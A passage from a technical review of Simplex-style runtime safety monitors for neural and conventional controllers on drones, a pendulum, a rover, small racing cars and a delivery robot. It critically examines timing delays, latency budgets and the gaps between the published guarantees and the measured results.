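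Desai and colleagues warn that if the period $\Delta$ is short and $S$ is large, the limits for switching to the backup and for switching back are close together, so the controllers may alternate more often. In their flight-control module, they made $S$ as large as the theory permits by including every state from which the drone cannot leave $R$ within $2\Delta$. The monitor uses the same test to decide when to switch to the backup, so the two limits coincide. After the neural controller regains control, it keeps it for at least one period but can lose it at the next check.

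### The drone experiments

Desai and colleagues flew a 3DR Iris, a small commercial quadcopter, both in reality and in a simulator that ran the drone's real autopilot software. Their crash counts come from the simulator. All obstacles in the simulated city were stationary and known in advance, there was no wind, and the software treated its estimate of the drone's state as correct.

The SOTER paper first shows why the drone needed protection. The controllers supplied with PX4, an open-source autopilot, are optimised for speed, and during fast manoeuvres the drone overshot and hit obstacles. With a controller built from data, the drone followed a figure of eight closely on most laps but strayed dangerously on others. Simplex is meant for controllers like these, which work most of the time but not always.

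Of the three protected software modules, the one for flight control used PX4's controllers as its untrusted part, so the main results concern a conventional autopilot, not a neural network. Its backup came from FaSTrack, which generates controllers that safely follow a planned path. The drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly a circuit of four points with the untrusted controller alone, which could crash the drone, 14 seconds under SOTER, and 24 seconds with the backup alone.

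A second module protected the battery. Charge changes more slowly than position, so its $\Delta$ was longer. The monitor orders a landing when

$$b - c < L,$$

where $b$ is the current charge, $c$ is the most the drone could use in $2\Delta$ under any command, and $L$ is the charge needed to land from its greatest height. It returns control only above 85%, which leaves a wide gap between the two limits. Desai and colleagues define the safe set here as any charge above zero. Taken literally, that breaks the condition on the backup, because a drone high in the air with 1% left may not be able to land. The reserve $L$ in the trigger makes up for this.

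The last module protected the route planner. Desai and colleagues put bugs into a standard planning algorithm so that some of its routes ran through obstacles, and the module had to keep those routes from reaching the drone. They also proved that the guarantees of well-formed modules still hold when the modules are combined, provided no two write to the same output. They left open how to coordinate modules when a switch in one requires a switch in another.

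In the stress test, the simulated drone flew between random points for 104 hours and covered about 1,505 km. The untrusted components were in control more than 96% of the time. Desai and colleagues counted 34 crashes and 109 cases in which a backup took over and prevented a potential failure.

### Why the drones crashed

Desai and colleagues found that in all 34 crashes, the monitor had switched to the backup but the backup had not run in time to save the drone. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the backup runs at least once every $\Delta$, because the computer running the simulation sometimes failed to run it that often.

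The nodes relied on the timers of an ordinary operating system, which may run a program later than scheduled if it is busy with other work. The compiler can confirm that the program declares a period of 60 ms for the backup, but it cannot make the computer keep to that period. SOTER also includes a testing tool that tries different orders in which the nodes might run. The tool explores only schedules that limit how far one node can fall behind another, so it can miss a backup that runs very late.

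The crash rate was high, at one every three hours. If the 109 rescues and the 34 crashes are separate events, the backup came too late in about a quarter of the emergencies. Desai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "safety is ensured without sacrificing the overall performance". That describes the theorem fairly, but not the software they ran. They kept the same figures and explanation in the version they published at a conference on dependable systems in 2019.

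There was no matching 104-hour run without SOTER, so we can't tell from these numbers how much it helped. We also can't use them to predict how often a real drone would crash, because a simulator can compete with the controllers for processor time, whereas a real drone's computer has other loads. Desai and colleagues don't report measurements of how late the backup was. If the module used the periods from the sample declaration, it had 90 ms of slack, so only a longer delay could have broken the guarantee.

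Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run tasks by their deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work. A hypervisor that reserves processor time for the trusted parts might also help. Without either, a longer $\Delta$ would give the backup more time, with the trade-off shown in the table above, but it would guarantee safety only if someone could bound the delay.

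### The version for the Robot Operating System

The original SOTER could already produce code for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software platform for robots. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the framework to make it easier to move between platforms. They wrote the robot's logic in P, a language for programs that react to events, and kept the controllers and safety checks in separate C++ modules. A programmer can therefore replace a controller without rewriting the logic around it.

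They also redefined $\Delta$. In their case studies, it is the number of upcoming waypoints (points along the planned route) that the monitor checks. A simulated drone explored a small walled area using a planner that had no information about the walls. If any of the next $\Delta$ waypoints was too close to a wall, the backup returned the drone to the middle. The drone behaved more cautiously near the walls with $\Delta = 2$ than with $\Delta = 1$.

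This check is weaker than the original in two ways. It examines only the route the drone is supposed to follow, while the original covers every command the controller could issue. A controller that overshoots, as PX4's did, can hit a wall even if all its waypoints are safe. The new check also looks ahead by a number of waypoints instead of a length of time. If the waypoints are 1 m apart, two of them cover 2 m, which is enough for the drone in the wall example to stop from 4 m/s but not from 5 m/s. The proof for $2\Delta$ therefore does not apply to the new check.

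In the other case study, two wheeled robots made deliveries under three monitors, for collisions, forbidden areas and battery charge. When several monitors raised an alarm at once, the robot handled them in that order, which the programmers had set by hand. Shivakumar and colleagues describe the drone monitor's answer as "near instantaneous" but give no upper limit on its computing time, and they report no crash counts or hours of operation.

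### Running the monitor and controller in one step

Yalcinkaya, Torfah and two colleagues returned to the scheduling problem in *ULGEN* (2023). Three of the four had worked on SOTER or its ROS version. They programmed a simulated robot to drive forward and brake at a set position, and ran it 100 times under SOTER and under their new framework, ULGEN. On a single thread, which runs one sequence of instructions at a time, the robot always stopped in time under both. With two threads, it failed to stop in time in 82% of the SOTER runs and in none of the ULGEN runs.

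Yalcinkaya and colleagues blame unpredictable thread scheduling, and point out that SOTER's theory does not specify which runs first when a monitor and a controller are due at the same moment. This alone should not invalidate the theorem, though, because checking $2\Delta$ ahead allows for a backup that has just missed its turn. They report neither the checking period nor the braking threshold used in the test, so the cause could also be nodes that ran late or a threshold without the full margin.

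ULGEN removes the wait for the backup's turn by running whichever controller the monitor chooses immediately, in the same uninterrupted step. The monitor then has to check safety only one decision interval ahead, which would reduce the required distance in the wall example from 4.45 m to 2.91 m. But the step can still start late. ULGEN also uses the operating system's timers, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues call "not reliable for hard real-time systems".

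## An inverted pendulum and a rover: delays measured on real hardware

SOTER's simulated drone crashed because an ordinary operating system ran the backup late. Nesti and colleagues built two physical machines in which the monitor and the backup have their own processor cores, and timed the software. One machine balances a pole and must react within milliseconds. The other is a small rover that drives along a corridor, relying on a sensor that delivers ten scans a second.

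### Two operating systems on one chip

In both machines, the neural network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the backup controller run in a separate "safe" domain on the same chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware, divides the chip between the two domains, each with its own operating system, memory, cores and devices. On the pendulum, Linux has three cores and the safe domain has one, which runs a real-time operating system called Erika3. Only the safe domain can access the sensors and the motor. It passes each state to Linux through shared memory and collects the network's command the same way. If Linux crashes or is hacked, it can therefore send a bad command, but it can't drive the motor directly.

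With its own core, the monitor no longer competes with other programs for processor time, but the cores still share a cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) and the route to main memory. A busy neural network can push the monitor's data out of the cache. The monitor then has to fetch the data again over a route the network is also using, which delays its answer but doesn't change it.

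Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, measured this effect on the same family of chips with four open-source hypervisors. A common defence is cache colouring, in which the hypervisor gives each domain memory that maps to a different part of the cache. Even with colouring, interference could slow a program by up to 60%. It could also delay interrupts by several orders of magnitude. The interrupt delays are more worrying because a periodic task such as the monitor normally starts when a timer interrupt arrives. Martins and Pinto recommend that hypervisors also limit each domain's memory traffic.

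Nesti and colleagues used a different hypervisor, CLARE, which can both partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. Costa and Moreira (2025) point out in *SP-IMPact* that designers still have to choose the cache shares and bandwidth budgets. Nesti and colleagues don't report their settings, or any test that times the monitor while Linux floods the memory with requests, so their claim that CLARE keeps delays bounded is based on its design. In the 2026 journal version of the study, three of the seven authors declared shares in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

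### The pendulum and its ellipsoid

The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. Its state consists of four values, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speed at which each angle is changing. The backup controller multiplies each value's deviation from its target by a fixed factor and adds the results to get the motor command.

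Nesti and colleagues approximate the recoverable set for this backup with an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional counterpart of an oval:

$$x^\top P x < 1.$$

Here $x$ lists the four numbers, measured from perfect balance, and $P$ is a 4 × 4 matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. They chose $P$ with an optimisation method from the original Simplex pendulum work that maximises the ellipsoid's volume. The left-hand side is an "instability index" that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

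The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index falls below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so at 0.1 the state is about a third of the way to the point where the backup takes over. Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by trial. This leaves a wide gap between the two limits, unlike in SOTER's flight-control module.

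The network has four inputs, 128 hidden units and one output, with only 769 parameters (640 weights and 129 biases). An evolutionary algorithm trained it in simulation over 250 generations of 50 candidates, with random pushes so that it would learn to withstand small disturbances. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that balancing a pole doesn't require a neural network, but they chose the pendulum because its fast motion makes it a hard test of timing.

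In their demonstration, a strong push disturbs the pole and the network's response makes matters worse. The monitor switches to the backup, which brings the pole back towards balance, and the network then resumes control. They show one such episode and don't say how many pushes they tried or how hard the pushes were.

### A late network and a late rescue

Two tasks in the safe domain set the timing. The monitor task runs every 2 ms and has the highest priority. The control task runs every 4 ms. Each time, it reads the sensors, sends the state to Linux, computes the backup's command, collects the network's latest output and sends the motor whichever command the monitor has selected.

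Nesti and colleagues timed these steps over 10,000 samples.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Send the state to Linux | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Collect the network's output | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Compute the instability index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Run the switching logic | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Complete path through Linux and the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

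The path through the network took between 0.289 and 3.976 ms against a limit of 4 ms, so the slowest sample was 24 µs under the limit. These times measure the delay of the neural controller, not the reaction time of the safety mechanism. If the network's output is late, the monitor finds no new message from Linux, treats this as a fault and switches to the backup. The safety argument holds whatever command the neural controller issues, including an outdated one. Late outputs therefore trigger the backup more often but don't use up the latency budget.

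The latency budget applies to the delay before the backup acts. Nesti and colleagues don't report measuring that delay, so this estimate comes from the task periods. The state may cross the threshold just after the monitor has run, which gives a detection latency of up to 2 ms. The control task may then take up to 4 ms to run and change the motor command, which is the interception latency. The total is up to 6 ms, plus about 0.01 ms of computing and the motor's response time.

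The true delay could be longer. The control task reads the sensors, and if the monitor uses those readings instead of taking its own, it does not detect a crossing that happens just after a reading until 4 ms later. The backup's command comes one control period after that, which brings the total to 8 ms. Part of the switching logic also runs in a low-priority task that executes only every 20 ms. If a switch had to wait for that task, the worst case would be 26 ms.

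Suppose the network controlling the half-metre pendulum from the first section drives the cart at full strength in the wrong direction until the backup takes over. A trigger at 8° then leaves 39 ms before the rod passes the point of no return at 11.7°. A delay of 6 ms would allow a trigger as high as 11.1°, but a delay of 26 ms would require one no higher than 9.1°. These angles would differ for the Furuta pendulum, which has different dimensions and a different motor.

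### The prediction they left out

The Furuta pendulum's monitor switches when the index reaches 1, at the edge of the estimated recoverable set, with no strip of this kind inside the ellipsoid. Unlike the car's monitor, it checks only the current state, not the states that could follow.

Nesti and colleagues write that guaranteeing stability requires the monitor to predict the state one step ahead, because a single wrong command could carry the pole out of the ellipsoid and even out of the true recoverable set. They omit the prediction because time and computing resources are tight, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the failure never occurred in their experiments.

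Nesti and colleagues' own measurements make the first reason hard to accept. Computing the index took at most 0.4 µs, and the monitor has 2 ms. In a linear model of the pendulum, the index after one step is highest at one of the two extreme motor commands, so two predictions would cover every command in between. That should take a few microseconds. This shortcut is only approximate, because the real pendulum isn't linear and the index could peak partway through the step. A full reachability calculation during operation would be more thorough, but Nesti and colleagues think such methods may be too demanding for a real-time system.

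A prediction one control period ahead would also be too short, because it would cover 4 ms and the estimated delay is at least 6 ms. SOTER looks two periods ahead for the same reason.

The second reason is better. If the true recoverable set is much larger than the ellipsoid, the space between them is a margin in which the backup can still recover a pole that has left the ellipsoid. But nobody has measured how wide that margin is, so the latency budget is unknown. It might be 50 ms or 3 ms, and it may depend on the direction in which the pole leaves.

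The evidence that the ellipsoid lies inside the true set comes from sampling. Nesti and colleagues simulated the backup from points on the ellipsoid's edge, then varied the model's parameters by 5% and repeated the simulations. The backup never failed. They acknowledge that sampling "cannot provide an absolute guarantee". The points were 0.05 apart, which is nearly 3° if the angles are in radians. An unrecoverable state could lie between them. A 5% variation also doesn't cover a motor that has lost half its strength.

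Nesti and colleagues don't mention any delay before the backup acts in these simulations. Adding one would be an easy way to estimate the latency budget. Each run would start at the edge and apply the worst command for 6 ms before handing over to the backup, and later runs would use longer delays until one failed. If the budget were too short, the monitor could switch earlier. They already suggest a threshold below 1 in case sampling finds unrecoverable states, and lowering it would also allow for the delay. For example, if the index can rise by at most 0.2 before the backup acts, a threshold of 0.8 is low enough.

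Their third reason, that the failure never occurred, is hard to weigh without knowing how many experiments they ran or how close the pole came to the true limit.

### Longest observed and longest possible

The 3.976 ms maximum is only the longest delay observed. At one sample per control period, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds of operation. If none of them was late, the true rate of late outputs could still, at 95% confidence, be up to 3 in 10,000, which is about one every 13 seconds at 250 outputs a second. This calculation assumes that the samples are independent and typical. Linux can cause rare, long delays when it does other work, such as writing to a disk, and a short test may miss them.

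Nesti and colleagues report only the minimum and maximum delays for this path, so we can't tell whether values near 4 ms were common. They also don't say whether the delays include the time a finished output waited for the control task to collect it. If they do, a maximum just below the task's 4 ms period is unsurprising, and the network itself may have been much faster.

Establishing a worst-case execution time requires analysing every path the program can take, together with the slowest behaviour of the hardware, including cache misses and interference from other cores. The pendulum's monitor is well suited to this analysis because computing the index takes 20 multiplications and 15 additions whatever the state is. The switching logic is less uniform, and its time varied 28-fold even in the isolated domain. There is still plenty of slack, because if every step in the table except the path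 through Linux took 100 times its longest observed time, the total would be about 1.3 ms. Unless interference is extreme, the lack of a proven limit on computing time therefore matters less for the pendulum than the missing strip.

The network's response time is much harder to bound. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, an earlier design by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues from the same group, proposed software for running networks with guaranteed limits on response time. The monitor would use those limits to decide when an output is late. The pendulum has no such software, and its network runs in Caffe, a general-purpose framework, under ordinary Linux. *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*, by Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues, uses chips with reconfigurable circuits and describes their timing as highly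 predictable. Faster or more regular outputs would reduce unnecessary switches to the backup, but they wouldn't shorten the 6 ms.

The earlier design also included a simulator that would look ahead and warn of dangerous commands. Biondi and colleagues made it optional because it needs a second copy of the network and an accurate model of the machine. The simulator would run in the untrusted domain, so it could prompt an earlier switch but couldn't replace a prediction in the trusted monitor.

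### The rover in the corridor

The second machine, an AgileX Scout Mini rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, had to drive about 20 m along a corridor with two turns and stop at a QR code. It measured distances with LiDAR, a sensor that scans the surroundings with laser pulses. The LiDAR delivered ten scans a second, so Nesti and colleagues ran all the rover's programs once every 100 ms.

The safe domain receives each scan, discards points higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45° to either side. It sends these to the network, which returns a forward speed and a turning rate. The safe domain then runs the monitor and commands the motors. Only the Linux domain uses the camera, which is for finding the QR code. The monitor and the network both use the LiDAR, so a fault that makes an obstacle seem farther away would give both a wrong distance.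 Nesti and colleagues recorded no such fault. They recommend adding a detector for sensor failures but did not build one.

The monitor compares the three distances with the limits of three safety zones.

| Rover's position | What the safe domain does |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Passes on the network's command |
| Zone 1 | Limits the speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Zone 2 | Limits the speed to 1 m/s |
| Zone 3, closest to the obstacle | Stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue |

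In the outer two zones, the network keeps control of the steering and the backup only caps the rover's speed, so the design lies between switching and filtering. Nesti and colleagues set the limits by experiment because the wheels slide on the corridor floor, which makes braking hard to model. To test the zones, they replaced the network's output with a constant command close to top speed and aimed the rover at a wall. The rover slowed in stages and stopped without hitting the wall. This is useful evidence for that rover on that floor, but it doesn't establish a recoverable set.

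In another test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor issued a stop command within one 100 ms scan period. That time excludes braking and may not be the longest possible delay. A box that lands just after a scan could go undetected for up to 100 ms, until the next scan. If the monitor and the motor program run on their own unsynchronised timers, each could add another 100 ms. The total delay could then reach 300 ms, in which the rover would travel 0.3 m at 1 m/s or 0.9 m at top speed before braking.

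The measured computing delays were much smaller than the periods. More than 99% of 10,000 test messages made the round trip between the domains in 10 µs or less. In 3,000 runs, about five minutes of driving, the safe domain's program consistently finished within its 100 ms deadline, including the time it spent waiting for the network.

That wait is a weakness because the rover's program waits for the network's output before running the monitor, so a stalled network can delay the safety stop until a timer ends the wait. On the pendulum, a late network output does not delay the safety response. The decision to stop the rover depends only on the three distances, so the program could make it before requesting the network's output.

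The timer runs under Linux. Nesti and colleagues needed Linux in both domains because it has drivers for the sensors and supports ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System. They removed internet access and unnecessary services from the safe domain's copy, which should make long delays rarer. But this Linux isn't a real-time operating system, and they give no proven limit on how late the timer could be.

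For the cyber-attack test, Nesti and colleagues let an outside user double every command from the neural network, which raised the maximum speed it could request from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor and entered the outer zones, where the safe domain capped its speed, and it reached the QR code without an emergency stop. They concede that this might not count as a proper cyber-attack. It changed the content of the commands but not their timing, so it did not test an attacker who floods the memory or delays each reply until the last moment.

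The test also shows that the argument for the small side zones doesn't hold during an attack. Nesti and colleagues kept these zones small because the corridor is only about 2 m wide and larger ones would have caused constant false stops. They argued that this was justified because the network can't request more than 1 m/s. But that limit is part of the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover got through that run safely, but for the argument to hold, the 1 m/s cap would have to be in the safe domain.

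## Small racing cars: when the safety check itself takes time

The pendulum's monitor computes its index in under a microsecond because Nesti and colleagues worked out the ellipsoid at design time. A precomputed region works less well for a car race, since the safe positions change whenever another car moves. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) instead had the monitor compute a new reachable set in every control period. The monitor can then account for the current obstacles, but the car keeps moving while it calculates.

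The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racer with a laser scanner, a camera and a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson TX2. Its control period is 50 ms. The monitor checks one second ahead and has 25 ms of each period to do so.

### Boxes that tighten until the time runs out

The exact reachable set usually cannot be computed, so the monitor encloses it in boxes. Each box gives a range of values for the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. Musau and colleagues extended an algorithm that Bak, Johnson and colleagues presented in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2015).

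1. The monitor takes the measured state, with an allowance for measurement error, and the command that the neural controller proposes. It assumes that the car will hold this command for the whole second.
2. It divides the second into ten steps and computes a box for each, large enough to contain every state the model allows during that step.
3. It enlarges the boxes by the size of the car and tests whether any of them overlaps an obstacle, the edge of the track or the space another car will occupy if it keeps its speed and direction.
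4. It estimates how long another pass would take with steps half as long. Twice as many boxes need about twice the time, and the monitor adds a margin. If the pass fits into the remaining time, the monitor repeats steps 2 and 3. Otherwise it decides on the basis of the last completed pass.

If that pass found no overlap, the car carries out the command. If it found one, the backup takes over.

Stopping early is safe because the boxes from every completed pass contain the whole reachable set. If large boxes miss the obstacles, the car will too, provided the model is right. If they hit an obstacle, the overlap may be somewhere the car can't reach, and a finer pass might remove it. Running out of time can therefore cause an unnecessary switch but not a missed collision. An unfinished pass that has covered half a second without an overlap gives no information about the other half, so the monitor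 has to let each pass finish, even if it misjudged the time needed and the pass overruns.

If the car drives diagonally across the map at 1.5 m/s, it moves 15 cm in a 100 ms step, and the corners of the box stick out 7.5 cm on either side of its path. Each halving of the step halves how far the corners stick out. The fifth pass, which has 160 boxes, reduces that distance from about 0.9 cm to 0.5 cm.

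On the laptop used for the timing tests, the monitor averaged about four passes in 10 ms and five in 25 ms. In the diagonal example, the extra pass tightens the boxes by about 0.5 cm, but the car can travel 2.3 cm in the extra 15 ms. The full benefit of refinement is greater, because each box starts from the previous one, including its empty corners, so the errors build up over the second. Even so, each further pass takes twice as long as the one before and tightens the boxes less.

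### What a longer look-ahead costs

Musau and colleagues chose a one-second look-ahead because the car could stop within that time from speeds below 1.5 m/s. A longer look-ahead gives earlier warning. But the monitor always starts with ten steps, so looking two seconds ahead would double the length of each step. Restoring the original step length would then take another pass and twice the computing time. The later boxes would also be larger because errors have longer to build up, which would cause more false alarms.

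The time spent computing uses up part of the latency budget. A car that needs the full second to stop from 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m if it brakes steadily. A passed check shows that the next 1.5 m of its path are clear, so the car can travel for up to half a second before it has to start braking. The position reading may be 25 ms old, the next check may be 50 ms away, and the check itself takes 25 ms. These delays add up to 100 ms, plus the motor's response time, which leaves plenty of slack.

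This calculation assumes a backup that brakes while holding the current steering angle, so that the car stays on the path the monitor has just checked. The F1/10's actual backup steers towards the widest gap at up to 0.3 m/s and stops only when an obstacle is less than 0.5 m away. It can therefore take the car off the checked path and onto one that the monitor has not shown to be clear. Musau and colleagues did not verify this backup. They acknowledge that their reachability algorithm has provable guarantees but the complete architecture does not.

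The monitor could compute the reachable set under the backup instead. Llanes, Abate and Coogan did this in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* for two 700 g drones, each carrying a Jetson TX2. Their program checks whether the backup could bring both drones into a small region already known to be safe within one second, whatever the disturbances. It then adjusts the commands to keep that possible, so it acts as a filter rather than switching to the backup. A run most often took 2.5 to 3.0 ms, and the control loop ran 100 times a second. In the flight test, an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart.

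However, the disturbances in that calculation were tiny. The largest sideways one was 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², about a twenty-millionth of the acceleration due to gravity. A light draught would exceed that, so the flight is better evidence that the calculation is fast than that the guarantee holds outdoors.

### Collisions with and without the monitor

Musau and colleagues tested three controllers in simulation. One was a neural network that steers from camera images and had learned by imitating a program that follows the centre line. The others were conventional programs, a path follower and a gap follower that had won an F1/10 competition in 2019. Each controller drove at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, with two or three cars on the track, and with and without fixed obstacles. There were five one-minute runs for each combination. The published collision percentages correspond to these totals:

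| Controller | Runs with a collision, without the monitor | Runs with a collision, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor helped the network and the path follower a great deal. Musau and colleagues write that it also meaningfully reduced the gap follower's collisions, but their own figures show an increase. With the monitor on, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at 0.5 m/s with two cars on the track, a setting where it had never crashed without the monitor. The backup drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and sometimes stops, while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into it from behind. Musau and colleagues don't give a cause, or explain why all 22 collisions with the monitor on happened with two cars on the track and none with three.

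In later experiments, a much longer look-ahead eliminated the collisions, but the backup controller drove far more of the time. This fits the idea that the backup needed more room than a one-second look-ahead gave it.

The backup was already in control much of the time at higher speeds. The monitor classified 80% to 98% of the network's commands as safe at 0.5 m/s, depending on the traffic and obstacles, but only 19% to 38% at 1.5 m/s. To regain control, the network had to produce 30 safe commands in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds.

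Uncertainty about the car increases the backup's share further. In separate simulations with exact model parameters and an exact position, the network drove 80% of the time. This fell to 45% when the monitor allowed for parameter errors of 30%. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network drove 77% of the time with exact parameters, but only 1.6% when the monitor allowed for errors of 45%. At that allowance, the total area of the boxes was about 240 times larger, and almost any command appeared to lead to a collision.

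The simulator also made the monitor's delay look shorter than it would be on a real car. It ran at about 61% of real-time speed on average, so during a check that took 25 ms on the computer's clock, only about 15 ms passed in the simulation.

### Computing times on the car

For the real car, Musau and colleagues report computing times but no collision counts. These figures come from 30 one-minute runs per row at 1 m/s.

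| Processor | Time allowed | Average check | Slowest check per run, averaged | Late checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (simulation) | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 0.27% |
| Laptop (simulation) | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 2.83% |
| Jetson TX2 (real car) | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| Jetson TX2 (real car) | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

At 20 checks a second, 0.03% is about one late check every three minutes. The 31.6 ms figure has a standard deviation of 17.8 ms, so in some runs the slowest check probably took about 50 ms, a whole control period. An isolated delay that long would still fit the latency budget of a backup that only braked, by the estimate above. But these are observed times on ordinary Linux, and Musau and colleagues say deriving a worst-case execution time would be prohibitively difficult with the Robot Operating System.

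The Jetson was faster on average than the laptop because the real track was narrow, just over 2 m at its widest point. Most commands there led towards a wall, and a pass ends as soon as it finds an overlap. When the way is clear, the monitor has to compute every box, so the Jetson's averages are a poor guide to how long the checks would take on an open track.

*WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021), published as work in progress, addressed the missing limit. In its version of the algorithm, a single factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of loop iterations, so the program can choose a precision that fits the time left. The smallest worst-case bound obtained was 32.861 ms on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor, which would exceed the F1/10's 25 ms allowance, though the processors differ.

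### Starting with a stored region and enlarging it

Storing the recoverable region in advance avoids most of this work, but the stored region is valid only for the track, backup controller and car model used to compute it. To cover conditions that may vary, such as the sharpness of a bend, designers have to assume the worst case everywhere, which makes the region smaller.

*Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. At design time, the method starts from a small set of states and computes every state the system could reach under the backup. If the calculation stops finding new states and none of those found is unsafe, the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely from any of them. These states form the initial recoverable region.

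During operation, the monitor allows a command if it would leave the car inside the region at the end of the control cycle. If the command would take the car outside, the monitor tries to prove that the backup could recover from there, usually by showing that it would bring the car back into the region. The proof is attempted for a slightly enlarged set of states so that, if it succeeds, it also covers similar situations later. The monitor then adds the new states to the region. If the proof fails, the backup takes over.

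Maderbacher and colleagues prove that, as with the original region, the backup never leads out of an enlarged region or into an unsafe state. Their method can also enforce rules with a time limit. In their racing example, the car may drive onto the kerb but must leave it within two time units.

The initial region took about 20 minutes to compute on a desktop computer. A simple membership check took about 10 ms, and extending the region took up to a second. A car moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 1.5 m in that second, so the neural controller can't keep driving while the monitor searches for a proof. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest switching to the backup immediately and running the proof in the background. A slow proof then reduces performance but not safety, because the backup takes over in a state it is known to handle. Over time, the region adapts to the route the controller tends to take.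 On a simulated Formula 1 track, the first lap needed many extensions and later laps needed about 40 each.

The size of the enlarged set affects how often the backup steps in. With the smallest setting tested, the monitor made 2,945 extensions and the backup stepped in 123 times. With a setting four times as large, the monitor made 803 extensions, but more proofs failed and the backup stepped in 268 times.

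The racing study does not test the latency budget. The simulated car can change speed instantly, so it needs no braking distance, and it can point only in a limited number of directions. The algorithm reads the state and finishes its check before the car moves, so the proof leaves out computing time. The monitored controller was a conventional path follower, not a neural network.

### Regions that depend on the bend ahead

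Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) avoid proofs during operation in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path. How well a backup can recover the robot depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a separate recoverable region for each. The computation took about 100 minutes for one version of the backup, and they compared 24 versions.

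While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and treats a state as recoverable only if it is in the recoverable regions for all of them. On a gentle bend it can ignore the regions for hairpins, which leaves the neural controller more room. The robot also has two backup controllers, a slow one with a larger recoverable region and a fast one that usually recovers sooner. A command passes if either could recover the robot from the predicted state. In simulation, having both gave a modest gain. The robot was on average 44 cm from the path when a backup took over, compared with 41 cm and 39 cm when it had only one of the two.

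The proof for each region covers only paths whose curvature stays within one range. The separate proofs therefore don't show that a state in two regions is safe if the curvature changes from one range to the other during the recovery, although Jäger and colleagues argue that it is. For example, the robot could start in both regions, recover for a second on a gentle bend, and leave the region for the sharp bend just before the path tightens. The gap may rarely matter, since the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m in 4,000 simulated runs on paths with changing curvature. Closing it would take a proof that lets the curvature vary.

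Jäger and colleagues warn that the monitor can also underestimate the curvature of a sharp turn, because on the real robot it averaged over many points along the path to suppress noise.

Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, well within the 50 ms control period. The robot's Intel Core i7 is much more powerful than the F1/10's Jetson, so the two sets of times aren't directly comparable. The 4.13 ms is only the longest time Jäger and colleagues observed, though they call it the worst case. They leave a formal timing analysis, and an explanation of why the slowest check took almost 150 times the average, to future work.

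The robot's response time was a much bigger problem. The monitor predicts the state by assuming that the proposed command continues for a set time. Jäger and colleagues injected steering faults and measured the robot's largest distance from the path for different prediction times.

| Prediction time | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
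| 50 ms | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 250 ms | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 500 ms | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 750 ms | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, predicting one control period ahead was enough, as the theory requires. On the real robot, only the 750 ms prediction kept it within the 1 m limit in every setting. With a 500 ms prediction, each backup stayed within the limit when used alone, but the two together broke it three times in tests on circular paths. The model leaves out wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits. The robot needed several hundred milliseconds of extra warning because of these omissions, whereas an instantaneous check would have saved at most 4 ms.

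Jäger and colleagues then had the robot driven by a neural network trained on recordings of a person steering it. They set the prediction time to 600 ms, between a value that had failed and one that had not. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and a backup took over about once per run, for at most about a second. These figures exclude the start and end of each run, where jumps in the planned path triggered the backup. Three runs are enough to show that the system works with a neural network, but not to establish that 600 ms is safe. Jäger and colleagues propose including the missing physical effects in the design-time calculation, so that the prediction time would come from a proof rather than trial and error.

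## Neural control of F-16 formations: checking commands before they are used

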